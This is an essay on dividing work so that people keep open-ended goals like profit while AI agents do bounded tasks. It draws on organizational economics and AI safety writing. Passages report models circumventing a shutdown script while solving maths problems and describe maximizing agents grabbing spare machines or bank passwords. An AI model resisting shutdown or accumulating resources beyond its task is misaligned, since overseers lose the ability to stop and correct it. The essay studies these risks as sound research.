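# Whether people can keep open-ended goals while AI does bounded tasks

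## Open-ended goals, bounded tasks and the proposed division of work

An open-ended objective is an aim for which more is always better. Profit is the usual example, since the owners of a company that earned $10 million last year would rather earn $11 million this year. Writers on artificial intelligence also call such aims unbounded. A bounded task has a finishing condition and limits on time, money and scope. "Reconcile these invoices by Friday for under $20" is a bounded task, which is finished when somebody has matched each invoice against a payment and listed the ones that do not match.

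An organization's top-level goal is the aim that all its other jobs serve. In a business that aim is mostly profit, and handling invoices matters because unpaid ones cost money. Goals at any level of an organization can be open-ended or bounded. A committee formed to hold one conference has a bounded top-level goal. An engineer near the bottom of an organization has an open-ended goal if her manager tells her to cut the computing bill as far as possible.

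A person or AI system with limited means can also have an open-ended goal. Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality is that real decision-makers have limited information, computing power and time, so they look for a course of action that seems adequate instead of the best one possible. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as running programs or sending emails, instead of only answering questions. These agents work with limited information, resources, authority and time. A bakery with two ovens has limits too, but its baker can still want more profit every year. The phrase "bounded task" refers to limits on the task, not on the means of whoever does it.

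### The arrangement and the pressures on it

Companies already pursue open-ended goals by assigning bounded tasks, which suggests a way to divide work between people and AI. People would decide what the company is trying to achieve, divide that into tasks and judge the results. AI systems would do the tasks, each with a finishing condition, a budget and a deadline, and then stop. The AI need not be weak. A system could be better than any accountant at reconciling invoices and still have no goal beyond reconciling the ones it was given. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described a version of this in which AI services work "in bounded time with bounded resources" and human decision-makers choose among the options that the services prepare.

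Three pressures work against the arrangement. One is the effort of coordination. Anyone doing part of the work needs to know enough about the other parts, and a single worker doing the whole job would not have to pass that knowledge on. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of writing his essay *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding while another did the writing.

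People are also slow. An agent that reconciles the invoices in four minutes may wait until Monday for someone to approve the result, while a competitor that drops the approval step can proceed immediately. The remaining pressure is that software can also do the work of management. Ngo argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. He expected the separate systems to merge into one that makes the decisions. He thought its owners might well give it a goal like "maximise shareholder value", which would transfer the open-ended goal from people to the AI.

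### Why a limited job looks safer

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, worry about that last step because an agent for which more is always better can use any additional money, computing power and time. Switching it off reduces the total it will reach. It therefore always has a reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, whether it is maximizing profit or paperclips.

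The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis in 2012, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lays out the argument that others have drawn from it. On this argument, self-preservation raises an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. Avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

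The hope is that a limited job removes most of an agent's reason to acquire more resources. An agent that matches invoices, for example, gains nothing from another server or another thousand dollars once it has matched the last one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, contrasts an AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users with what Bostrom called a "Sovereign", which makes its own long-range plans and runs its own open-ended operations. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities.) His example of a task is painting all the cars on Earth pink, which is a huge job but has an end. To do it safely, among other requirements, the AI should not want to control any resources beyond what the painting needs, and it should check with its user before taking hold of new ones.

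A limit should also contain the damage from a badly stated goal, and every written goal leaves something out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem mathematically. People give an agent a proxy for what they really want, and the proxy contains a limited number of bits of information about their wishes. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe, and people would do better with a policy that ignored the proxy. If people hold the agent's capability down with a penalty that keeps its behaviour close to the best policies available without the proxy, the same proxy becomes useful, and the agent can improve on the status quo. The penalty limits how hard the agent optimizes but doesn't fix the flaws in the goal.

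The argument for fearing open-ended agents may be weaker than it looks. Thorstad points out that an agent can have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that self-preservation can serve one of them while harming the rest. We can't conclude whether an agent will resist shutdown without assumptions about which goals it has and how it weighs them. If he is right, limiting an AI's goals removes a smaller danger than that argument suggests.

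The other reason is that an agent with a bounded task still has a motive to stay switched on until it finishes. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch milk will choose the safer of two roads because it cannot fetch the milk if it is destroyed. Fetching milk is about as limited as a task can be, and that limit caps how much staying switched on is worth and for how long.

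One experiment that Thorstad discusses comes close to testing this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command that called up the next one. Partway through, the models were told that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour entirely in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to call the next problem.

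Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. That seems fair, and one harmless task done by models from 2025 is poor evidence of any drive to survive. But the result does count against the idea that giving an agent a finite list of work is enough to make it stop when people want it to.

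### A bounded instruction and a bounded agent

An instruction can be limited without the agent that carries it out being limited. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose that the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. It earns no extra points for extra water, so the goal looks modest. But the broom chooses whichever action maximizes its expected score, which here is just the probability that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has buckets to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, since there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. *task goal*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains that a careful reasoner never assigns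 a probability of exactly 1, because its cameras or memory might be faulty, so one more bucket always helps a little.

The same thing happens with the invoices. Suppose that an agent's chance of getting them all right is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the amount of resources it spends. This is an ordinary case of diminishing returns, in which each extra unit removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. At R = 5 the chance of success is 99.3%, and at R = 10 it is 99.995%. Few managers would double the resources to gain about two thirds of a percentage point. An agent that maximizes the chance of success would, and it would then go on to R = 20, because the formula never reaches 100%. Until Friday it acts much like an agent with an open-ended goal. It rechecks every match over and over, it rents spare machines in case the first one breaks down, and it has a use for any password that would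 let it confirm a payment at the bank.

Putting a price on resources gives the agent a reason to stop spending. Suppose correct invoices are worth $1,000 to the company and each unit of resources costs $1. The agent then stops when another unit would add less than $1 of expected value. This happens where 1,000 × e^(−R) = 1, so R is about 6.9 and the chance of success is 99.9%. But this limits only the use of things that have a price. If the agent isn't charged for using idle machines or pestering suppliers, it has no reason to hold back on either.

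Another fix is to ask for a plan that is likely enough to succeed, rather than as likely as possible. *task goal* gives the rule of carrying out a plan that has at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron at least 90% full. In the formula above, 95% requires an R of about 3. An agent following this rule gains nothing from R = 4, but it loses nothing either, and a plan with R = 300 or one that floods the workshop would satisfy the rule just as easily. Yudkowsky adds that such an agent is not stable, because it could rewrite itself into a maximizer and still satisfy the rule. He wanted an agent that paints one car pink, sees that the job has gone well and stops, without looking for tiny further improvements. Arbital's *Mild optimization* lists a dozen other names for this property, including "good-not-great optimization". In 2016 Yudkowsky considered it an open problem.

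A real bound has to limit effort and means as well as the result, and it has to apply to the system's internal parts. Arbital's *Limited AGI* requires that the AI want or try to do only a bounded amount "at every level of internal organization". A system with a modest overall task might still contain a part that tries to improve memory use as far as possible.

This reasoning is about idealized maximizers, but most current agents are built on language models, which nobody gives a scoring formula for invoices. A language model may stop when the work looks finished, but that has to be tested. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in text simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs for each model. In one simulation, the model had to hold two quantities near their targets, much as a body regulates itself, and lost points for overshooting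 or falling short. Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into a pattern that lost it points, such as neglecting one objective or driving a number far past its useful level. The models were weak by present standards, and the researchers found the patterns partly by reading logs, so the study doesn't establish how often a 2026 system would do this. It does show that systems nobody built to maximize anything can turn a limited target into open-ended behaviour.

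Some developers now write limits on effort and means into their rules for agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an agreed scope for any autonomous work. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must keep to the same scope. The model may not pursue self-preservation or the accumulation of computing power, data or credentials as aims of its own. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before booking anything.

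These are the right things to limit, but the limits differ in strength. A timer or a spending cap can run in software outside the model, so it works whatever the model does. An instruction to keep side effects small works only as well as the model follows it, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also has agents fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the world, and an agent that fills in a detail partly sets its own bounds.

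A division of labour in which people keep the open-ended goal depends on more than careful instructions. It also depends on whether the work can be split into jobs that separate workers can finish without constantly consulting each other, and whether firms will keep it split when a rival gets faster or cheaper results by merging the jobs and removing the people between them. Even if every job is limited and every agent stops on time, the whole may not be limited. An ordinary company, for example, keeps trying to earn more after its bookkeeper has finished the week's invoices and gone home.

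## How a firm turns profit into jobs with an end

The bookkeeper can go home because other people have already turned "earn more" into a list of tasks. They do this in stages, each time replacing an aim nobody could finish with a smaller one that somebody can.

### From profit to a weekly order

An imaginary grocery chain with 40 shops earned $10 million last year on sales of $500 million. Its owners want to earn more, but that wish doesn't give anyone a specific job to do. The directors first choose a strategy, meaning a bet on where the extra profit will come from. They bet that shoppers pick a supermarket for its fresh fruit and vegetables. They could have bet on lower prices or more shops, and no calculation would have settled the choice.

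The finance team then writes an annual budget. Sales should reach $520 million, the goods should cost $390 million, and wages, rent and everything else should cost $118 million. That leaves a profit of $12 million, so the aim now has a number and a date. The firm divides this aim among its departments. Fruit and vegetables gets a sales target of $60 million and must keep 30% of it after paying for the goods. The head of the department divides her target among buyers who each look after a few products.

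One of the firm's buyers has to order the following week's strawberries by noon every Tuesday. He may spend at most $50,000, and the shops may run out in no more than one week in ten. Suppose a punnet costs $2 and demand is normally distributed around a forecast of 20,000 punnets, with a standard deviation of 2,000. An order of about 22,600 punnets covers demand in nine weeks out of ten. It costs about $45,000, which is under the cap, so he places it and starts on the raspberry order.

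The buyer's instructions don't mention profit, but somebody above him made a judgement about it when setting the stock-out limit. Suppose punnets sell for $3 and unsold ones are thrown away, so a missed sale loses $1 and a wasted punnet loses $2. To maximize profit on strawberries alone, the buyer would order about 19,100 and run out in two weeks out of three. At the larger order, the last punnet goes to waste nine times out of ten, which costs $1.80 on average. The chain recovers that only if a missing punnet would cost it at least $18. This could be true if a shopper who finds no strawberries does the whole weekly shop at a competitor. The buyer can't know whether that happens, but he doesn't need to know it to do his job well.

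*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), describes this kind of translation as a way of making impossible decisions possible. People replace "abstract, global goals" with subgoals that they can observe and measure, and they divide the deciding among specialists. Simon thought large organizations made sense only as a way to cope with how little people can understand and compute. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* (Linder and Foss, 2018) recounts an earlier paper in which he broke an organization's goals into constraints on the people in particular roles. The spending cap and the stock-out limit are such constraints, and they have little to do with the buyer's own reasons for taking the job.

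In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) concluded that the profit motive gets into large organizations "only by indirect means". He also thought that these organizations often work very well. This matters for the proposed division of work with AI because it implies that a worker can serve an open-ended goal competently without having that goal.

### Acceptable levels

The budget in the example sets a target of $12 million, although the owners would prefer $13 million. The habit of setting such targets is central to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. They worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. According to Augier's *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009), the group complained that standard economics paid too little attention to the institutional and mental limits on how firms decide.

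In Cyert and March's account, a large firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. They settle on acceptable levels for several measures, typically production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, rather than agreeing to maximize one. While results stay above those levels, people mostly carry on as before. When a result falls below its level, they consider possible fixes one at a time and take the first that seems good enough. If two goals conflict, managers often attend to one now and the other later. For example, managers of a store chain that has missed its margin target might cut waste in March and turn to empty shelves in June.

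An acceptable level has to come from somewhere. Luo and Shinkle (2024) list the theory's three reference points, which are the firm's past target, its own past results and the results of comparable firms. Cyert and March combined them in a weighted average:

new target = a × (old target) + b × (own result) + c × (peers' result), where a + b + c = 1.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a chain that aimed for $12 million and earned $13.2 million, while similar chains earned $12 million, would aim for $12.36 million next year. If it beats its target by 10% every year while its peers only match that target, the target rises by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. Each year's goal is bounded because managers can relax once they reach it, but the goals can keep rising without limit.

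Simon observed that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when times are hard. He allowed that in the long run the result might match the best possible choice, once the effort of searching is counted. So a firm that satisfices, his word for accepting what is good enough, can still pursue an open-ended goal over decades, without the pressure to earn every possible dollar this week. That slack is useful to anyone worried about maximizers, but it lasts only as long as the people who revise the targets preserve it.

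### Hiring someone before the work is known

The buyer's job is easy to write down because every Tuesday is much like the last, but most jobs include work that nobody could have listed on the day of hiring. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, used this to explain why firms have employees. A customer in a sales contract pays for a specific thing, whereas a worker in an employment contract accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the tasks later, within a range both accept. Simon later gave the example of a secretary. When the employer hires her, he doesn't know which letters he will need, and she doesn't much care which ones she types.

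A small calculation shows the value of the delay. Suppose the grocery chain wants an extra worker on Saturday evenings, half of which are busy and half quiet.

| Task | Value on a busy evening | Value on a quiet evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the tills | $200 | $60 | $130 |
| Stocking shelves | $80 | $160 | $120 |
| Whichever the manager picks that evening | $200 | $160 | $180 |

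The contract for till work is the better of the two fixed contracts, but an employee whom the manager can direct on the night is worth $50 more than that contract. If the employee doesn't mind which job she does, nearly all of the $50 is gain.

The same reasoning explains why the range has limits. Suppose unloading lorries is worth $170 on a quiet evening, but it hurts the worker's back and she would want $60 extra to do it. A manager who could assign any task would order it, because $170 beats the $160 from shelves. She expects this, so she asks for another $30 in average wages, since half her evenings are quiet. The manager gains only $5 on average, so both do better if the contract rules out lorries.

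Economists still disagree about how much of this is right. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, modelled an employer and a worker who each have private information about what a task is worth or costs. The important difference in the model was that a contractor can decline the work on a given day or demand a higher price, while an employee has already agreed to turn up. This matters even when the job has only one task, which fits the long history of wage labour in very specialized work. Raith also found fewer reasons than Simon did to limit the range of tasks in a job. If a task is sometimes worth doing, it is usually better to include it, because an order reveals how much the employer values the task, and the two can then renegotiate a bad order.

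The two accounts lead to different views of an AI agent. An agent that produces one report for a fixed price resembles a sales contract. An agent that takes instructions within an agreed scope as the work unfolds resembles Simon's employee. But in Raith's model the employee obeys because the firm can dismiss her and she would lose a wage worth keeping. An AI agent has no wage to lose, so its training and the software around it have to keep it within its scope. A company can't assume that an agent will stay there merely because human employees mostly do.

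### How much of the profit aim to hand down

Firms also delegate parts of the profit calculation. Management accountants sort a company's units into responsibility centres according to what each manager is responsible for. OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers* lists five types, one of which is a variation on the cost centre. The other four can be ranked by how much the manager is responsible for.

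| Centre | Its manager answers for | Example in the grocery chain | Decisions left to people above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost centre | Costs | A warehouse | How much to ship, and to which shops |
| Revenue centre | Sales | A team selling lunches to offices | What the lunches cost to make |
| Profit centre | Sales and costs | A single shop | Whether to extend the shop or close it |
| Investment centre | Profit and the assets used to earn it | A division of small convenience stores | How much money the division gets, and whether to keep it |

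Managers at the top level have a good deal of freedom. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, those who run investment centres control what to produce and how.

The ladder measures how much of the business a manager answers for, not whether the manager's goal has an end. Like the engineer with the computing bill, a warehouse manager whose boss wants pallets shipped as cheaply as possible is on the bottom rung but has an open-ended goal. A shop manager with a profit target of $300,000 answers for more of the business than the warehouse manager but has a goal with an end.

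Jensen and Meckling (1999), in *Specific Knowledge and Divisional Performance Measurement*, argued that each kind of centre is a way of putting decisions where the useful knowledge is. Headquarters can run a cost centre if it knows the right quantity, quality and price. If only the local manager knows these things, a profit or investment centre works better. *Determinants of Responsibility Centre Choices* (2021) describes the choice as a trade-off. Sending knowledge up to headquarters causes delays, while sending decisions down means paying for measurement and rewards to keep the manager on course.

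The chemical company du Pont ran into the first problem around 1920. It had grown by making explosives, with one department handling manufacturing for the whole company and another handling sales. After the First World War it expanded into paints, dyes and other products. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *Strategy and Structure* (1962), described how it lost money on paint while smaller specialist firms made a profit. Selling explosives by the ton to mines had little in common with selling paint by the can, and only top executives oversaw both the manufacturing and the sale of any one product. In 1921 the company reorganized into product divisions, each with a general manager who ran its manufacturing and sales and was responsible for the return on the money invested in it.

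General Motors reached the same structure by taking some control back from its divisions, whereas du Pont had delegated profit, which saved its top managers from decisions they couldn't make well. General Motors' founder, William Durant, had bought up car companies and largely let them run themselves. This nearly ruined the firm when car sales collapsed in 1920, because the divisions were holding far more materials than they could use and the company had to borrow heavily. Durant left, and the owners wanted more control. Under a plan by Alfred Sloan, the divisions kept responsibility for their own profits, but headquarters took control of cash, large investments and the forecasts that production had to follow.

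The way a firm measures delegated profit can lead a good manager to the wrong decision, even when her goal is as close to the owners' own as "earn a high return." Suppose the convenience-store division earns $20 million on $100 million of assets, a return of 20%. It could build new stores for $10 million that would earn $1.5 million, or 15%. The owners would want the new stores, because they could get only 10% elsewhere. But building them lowers the division's return to 19.5%, so a manager judged on that percentage will refuse. One solution is to judge her on residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the money used. At a 10% charge, the new stores raise residual income from $10 million to $10.5 million, so she builds them.

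### What the splitting leaves over

Even when every job has a description, some problems belong to none of them. Suppose the chain's bakery division makes a loaf for $1.00 and charges the shops $1.60. The shops spend another $0.50 selling it, and customers will pay $2.00. The shops would lose $0.10 a loaf, so they stop ordering, even though the chain as a whole would have made $0.50. Both managers did their jobs properly. Accountants call this the transfer pricing problem, and it is a standard topic in textbook chapters such as *Performance Evaluation of Business Units*. Somebody with authority over both divisions has to change the price or tell the shops to buy the bread anyway.

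Simon had run into a subtler version of this problem as a young researcher in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The agency heads seemed to agree about the programme's purpose, and neither seemed to be trying to expand his own agency, but they argued constantly about how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested that they should spend on each until the last dollar did equal good in both, but nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place where children played with adults to guide them. Their shared goal didn't settle the dispute because each man interpreted it differently.

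The buyer's spending cap and stock-out limit can conflict in weeks that nobody planned for. If a heatwave raises the strawberry forecast to 26,000 punnets, he needs about 28,600 to keep to the stock-out limit, but they cost $57,000, which is over his cap. He asks the head of his department, who may find the extra $7,000 by ordering fewer apples. She can do this sensibly only because she knows what the two rules were for. A rule for heatwaves wouldn't help if the next surprise were a lorry drivers' strike.

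Choosing which jobs should exist is the hardest part to delegate. Someone whose job is to buy strawberries well will not find out that the chain should stop selling them. Simon and DeWitt Dearborn gave executives a business school case and compared their views of the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. Simon argued more broadly that there is no single correct way to divide a goal into subgoals. The division depends on the knowledge and experience of whoever makes it, and sometimes on their self-interest and desire for power.

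Someone must be responsible for all this, and in the grocery chain it is the department heads and, above them, the directors. People who propose to keep the open-ended goal and leave bounded tasks to AI would be keeping this remaining work, which involves much more than writing "maximize profit". How much of it there is depends on how strongly the jobs interact. A chain with a strike, a heatwave and a dispute over bread in the same week would need its directors closely involved.

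### An advertising budget with a maximizer inside it

Businesses already hand one open-ended piece of this work to software. Advertisers on Google can choose a bidding strategy called "Maximize conversions". A conversion is any customer action the advertiser chooses to count, such as a purchase. The advertiser sets an average daily budget, and Google's system decides what to bid in each auction for ad space to get as many conversions as it can within that budget. In Performance Max campaigns, the system also decides where the ads run, including search pages, YouTube and Gmail, and how to combine the advertiser's pictures and text.

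The budget is a limit enforced from outside, so it holds however badly the bidding goes. Under Google's usual billing rules, a day's charge can reach twice the average daily budget, but a month's charge can't exceed 30.4 times that budget. A grocer who sets $500 a day might pay $1,000 on a given Tuesday but will pay at most $15,200 in the month.

The objective is still open-ended. The strawberry buyer stopped at 22,600 punnets with nearly $5,000 unspent, because he had enough. No sales total makes the bidding system stop, so it will generally try to spend the whole budget. It has limits on money and time but no finishing condition, so it meets only half of the definition of a bounded task. For a campaign of $500 a day this hardly matters, because $500 of advertising can't do much damage, and the cap gives a worried owner most of the protection a bound would.

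But the budget caps only money. If an advert wins sales by irritating people or by making the strawberries sound cheaper than they are, the lost goodwill doesn't count against the budget. The grocer can also raise the cap. Suppose the platform reports $4 of sales for each dollar of advertising. The grocer wants more profit, so she doubles the budget, and she doubles it again if the next report looks as good. A person with an open-ended goal and a system with a limited budget can together behave much like a system with no limit.

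She may also be judging her ads by the wrong number, sales per dollar spent. If her shops keep 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, spending $1 on ads to get $4 of sales gains her nothing. Google lets advertisers set a target for this number, which helps, but the target is an average. A campaign that averages $5 of sales per ad dollar can include a last $100 of spending that brought in only $2 per dollar.

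Some of the reported sales would have happened without the adverts. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) tested this by experimentally switching off eBay's paid search adverts. Adverts shown to people who had searched for "eBay" had no measurable short-term benefit, because those people clicked the free link instead. Other search adverts won over new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative. The result is old, and eBay is very well known, so a small grocer with no reputation might do better.

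Whoever counts the sales therefore has a lot of influence over the budget. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the newsletter *Stratechery* in 2025 that he wanted businesses to be able to state an objective, connect a bank account and leave the rest to Meta. They would not need to make adverts, choose an audience or measure anything beyond reading the results Meta gave them. On the accountants' ladder, such a system would be a revenue centre that kept its own books, run by a company that earns more when the budget goes up. The grocer would still set the cap, but mostly on evidence from a delegate who knows more than she does. To check that evidence herself, she could turn the adverts off in some towns for a few weeks, as eBay did, and see what happened to sales.

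## Why some work cannot be cut into independent pieces

A small model shows how much the grocery chain can lose when two of its jobs affect each other.

Suppose the fruit department chooses how far to improve its range, x, and the bakery chooses how far to improve its own, y. The chain's weekly profit from the two, in thousands of dollars, is

profit = 10x + 10y − x² − y² + cxy.

The last term is the interaction between the departments. Without it, they would be two separate businesses in which improvement pays at first and then costs more than it brings in. If c is positive, shoppers who come for better fruit also buy more bread, so each department's improvements make the other's more valuable. A fruit manager who ignores the bakery maximizes 10x − x² and chooses x = 5, and a bakery manager who ignores the fruit likewise chooses y = 5. Someone in charge of both would choose 10/(2 − c) for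 each.

| c | Best possible profit | Profit when x = y = 5 | Share lost | Rounds of messages needed to get within 1% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.6 | 55 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 25% | 3 |
| 1.8 | 500 | 95 | 81% | 21 |

The share of possible profit lost is always c²/4. At c = 0.2, it isn't worth paying anyone to coordinate the departments, because the chain would recover at most about $560 a week. At c = 1, the chain loses a quarter of its possible profit, even though both managers calculated correctly for their own departments.

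The last column is for managers who talk to each other. In each round they exchange their latest choices, and each then picks what is best for the whole chain given the other's choice. At c = 1 both choices go from 5 to 7.5, then 8.75, then 9.375, where the chain earns 99.6. At c = 1.8 they need 21 rounds, so the chain might as well put one person in charge of both departments.

### Strong blocks and weak links

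*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) shows when people can safely ignore weak interactions. It studies "nearly decomposable" systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong effects inside each group and effects close to zero between groups. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the idea with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

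In this example, rooms A and B have two cubicles each. The numbers below are the rates at which heat flows between cubicles, per hour and per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The 1s form two strong blocks, and the 0.01s are the weak links between them. Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 20, 14 and 16 degrees. Temperature differences within a room halve about every 21 minutes, so after three hours both cubicles in room A are at about 24.7 degrees and both in room B are at about 15.3. Each room is close to its own starting average, and the other room has had little effect. The gap between the rooms halves only every 35 hours, but after a week it is down to a third of a degree.

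Simon concluded that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their totals or averages. This is why one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours. He thought organizations were like this, because most people deal mainly with one boss, a few subordinates and a few colleagues. The strawberry buyer doesn't need to know what the bakers did this week, but if the bakery overspends all year, he finds out when his own cap shrinks.

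Bounded tasks usually have short deadlines, so whoever does them can usually ignore the weak links, just as a person with a three-hour job in room A can ignore room B. A person responsible for next week's temperature has to consider both rooms. The owners' goal has no deadline, so they will eventually feel the effect of every link that the weekly jobs left out. If the chain runs constant discounts that slightly damage its reputation, no buyer would see the effect in any one week's figures, but it might determine whether the chain is still in business in 20 years.

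Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest link between groups and on the structure of the groups themselves. Simon admitted that very few of all imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought such systems were common in nature. He also noted an exception in the economy, where most industries trade heavily with only a few others but households buy from nearly all of them, so consumption doesn't fit inside any one block. The chain's shoppers have the same effect on a smaller scale, because they walk past the fruit on the way to the bread.

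The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, found the idea "a little optimistic". He argued that the links cutting across the blocks are nonlinear, so nobody can predict their effects in general. This is a fair worry for a business, because a supermarket's fruit and bakery departments may hardly affect each other for years until a contaminated batch of strawberries keeps shoppers out of the whole store.

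### Two watchmakers

Splitting work can be worth some loss because a worker who fails partway through a small job has less to redo. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each had about 1,000 parts. If Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it fell to pieces. Hora put together stable subassemblies of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger piece, and made a watch from ten of those. He had to complete 111 small assemblies per watch, but when he answered the phone he lost only the one he was working on.

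Suppose there is a 1% chance that a call interrupts either man each time he adds a part. Hora completes about nine out of ten subassemblies. Tempus completes fewer than 50 watches per million attempts, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.00004. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

That figure is about twice what it should be, because Simon used the work lost per phone call where he needed the work lost per finished assembly. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for an MIT computing course, passes on a correct method. Adding one part takes T = 1/0.99 tries on average, and each failure sends the watchmaker back to the start of that assembly. The expected number of steps to assemble k parts is then T + T² + … + T^k. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps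 per subassembly and 1,174 per watch, so Tempus takes 1,973 times as long.

If the phone never rang, Hora would need 1,110 steps to Tempus's 1,000, because he also has to join his subassemblies. By the same formula, they would be equally fast if the phone rang about once for every 5,000 parts. Breaking up a job helps when the work is likely to go wrong or stop partway. Otherwise it only adds the work of joining the pieces.

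It also helps to know whether each piece is right before fitting it to the rest. Simon's example was a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500 attempts, because the safecracker can set each dial correctly before moving to the next.

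The strawberry buyer gets fairly clear feedback every weekend, when he sees how many punnets the shops sold and threw away. The directors get less clear feedback on their bet on fresh fruit, because if profits fall, they can't easily tell whether the bet was wrong or whether the problem was the prices, the locations or the staff.

### Choosing where to cut

Few jobs divide naturally into parts, so someone has to choose the boundaries. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program produced an index that listed each line of text once for each of its words. "The Architecture of Complexity" would appear under A as "Architecture of Complexity The", and also under C, O and T.

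The usual way to divide a program into modules, or separately written parts, was to follow the order of processing. One module read the lines, another rotated them, another sorted them and another printed them. Parnas instead gave each module a decision that might later change, such as how to store the text, and hid that decision from the other modules. He called this information hiding. The finished program could be identical either way, but if someone decided to store the text differently, programmers who had followed the order of processing would have to revise every module, while those who had hidden the decision would revise only one.

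Du Pont's product divisions followed a similar logic, because they kept most decisions about selling paint inside the paint business.

Parnas also got one of his own module boundaries wrong. He specified the order in which his rotating module would supply the lines, though the rest of the program didn't need that order. This ruled out a version that produced the lines alphabetically from the start, with no sorting left to do. He called it a design error and saw it only in hindsight, even though a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two.

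In their 2000 book *Design Rules*, the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed the idea of hidden decisions into a theory of how industries organize themselves. One of their tools, the design structure matrix, lists every design decision along both the rows and the columns, with a mark wherever one decision depends on another. It resembles the table of heat flows, with decisions in place of cubicles. Where the marks form blocks, a firm can give each block to a separate team, but a mark outside the blocks means that two teams have to keep consulting each other.

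Designers can remove those stray marks by making some decisions first and requiring everyone to follow them. Baldwin and Clark call these decisions design rules. A laptop maker that fixes the shape and voltage of the battery slot, for example, lets the battery and screen teams work independently. Their main historical case was IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. IBM's rules let separate teams design processors and disk drives, and also let other firms sell drives that plugged into IBM's machines.

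The main attraction of a modular design is that a firm can improve one module at a time. Suppose a laptop has two parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to be worth $1 million more or $1 million less than the old one. If the new parts work only with each other, the firm must accept both or neither, and it gains $0.5 million on average. If it can replace either part alone, it keeps only the improvements and gains $1 million on average.

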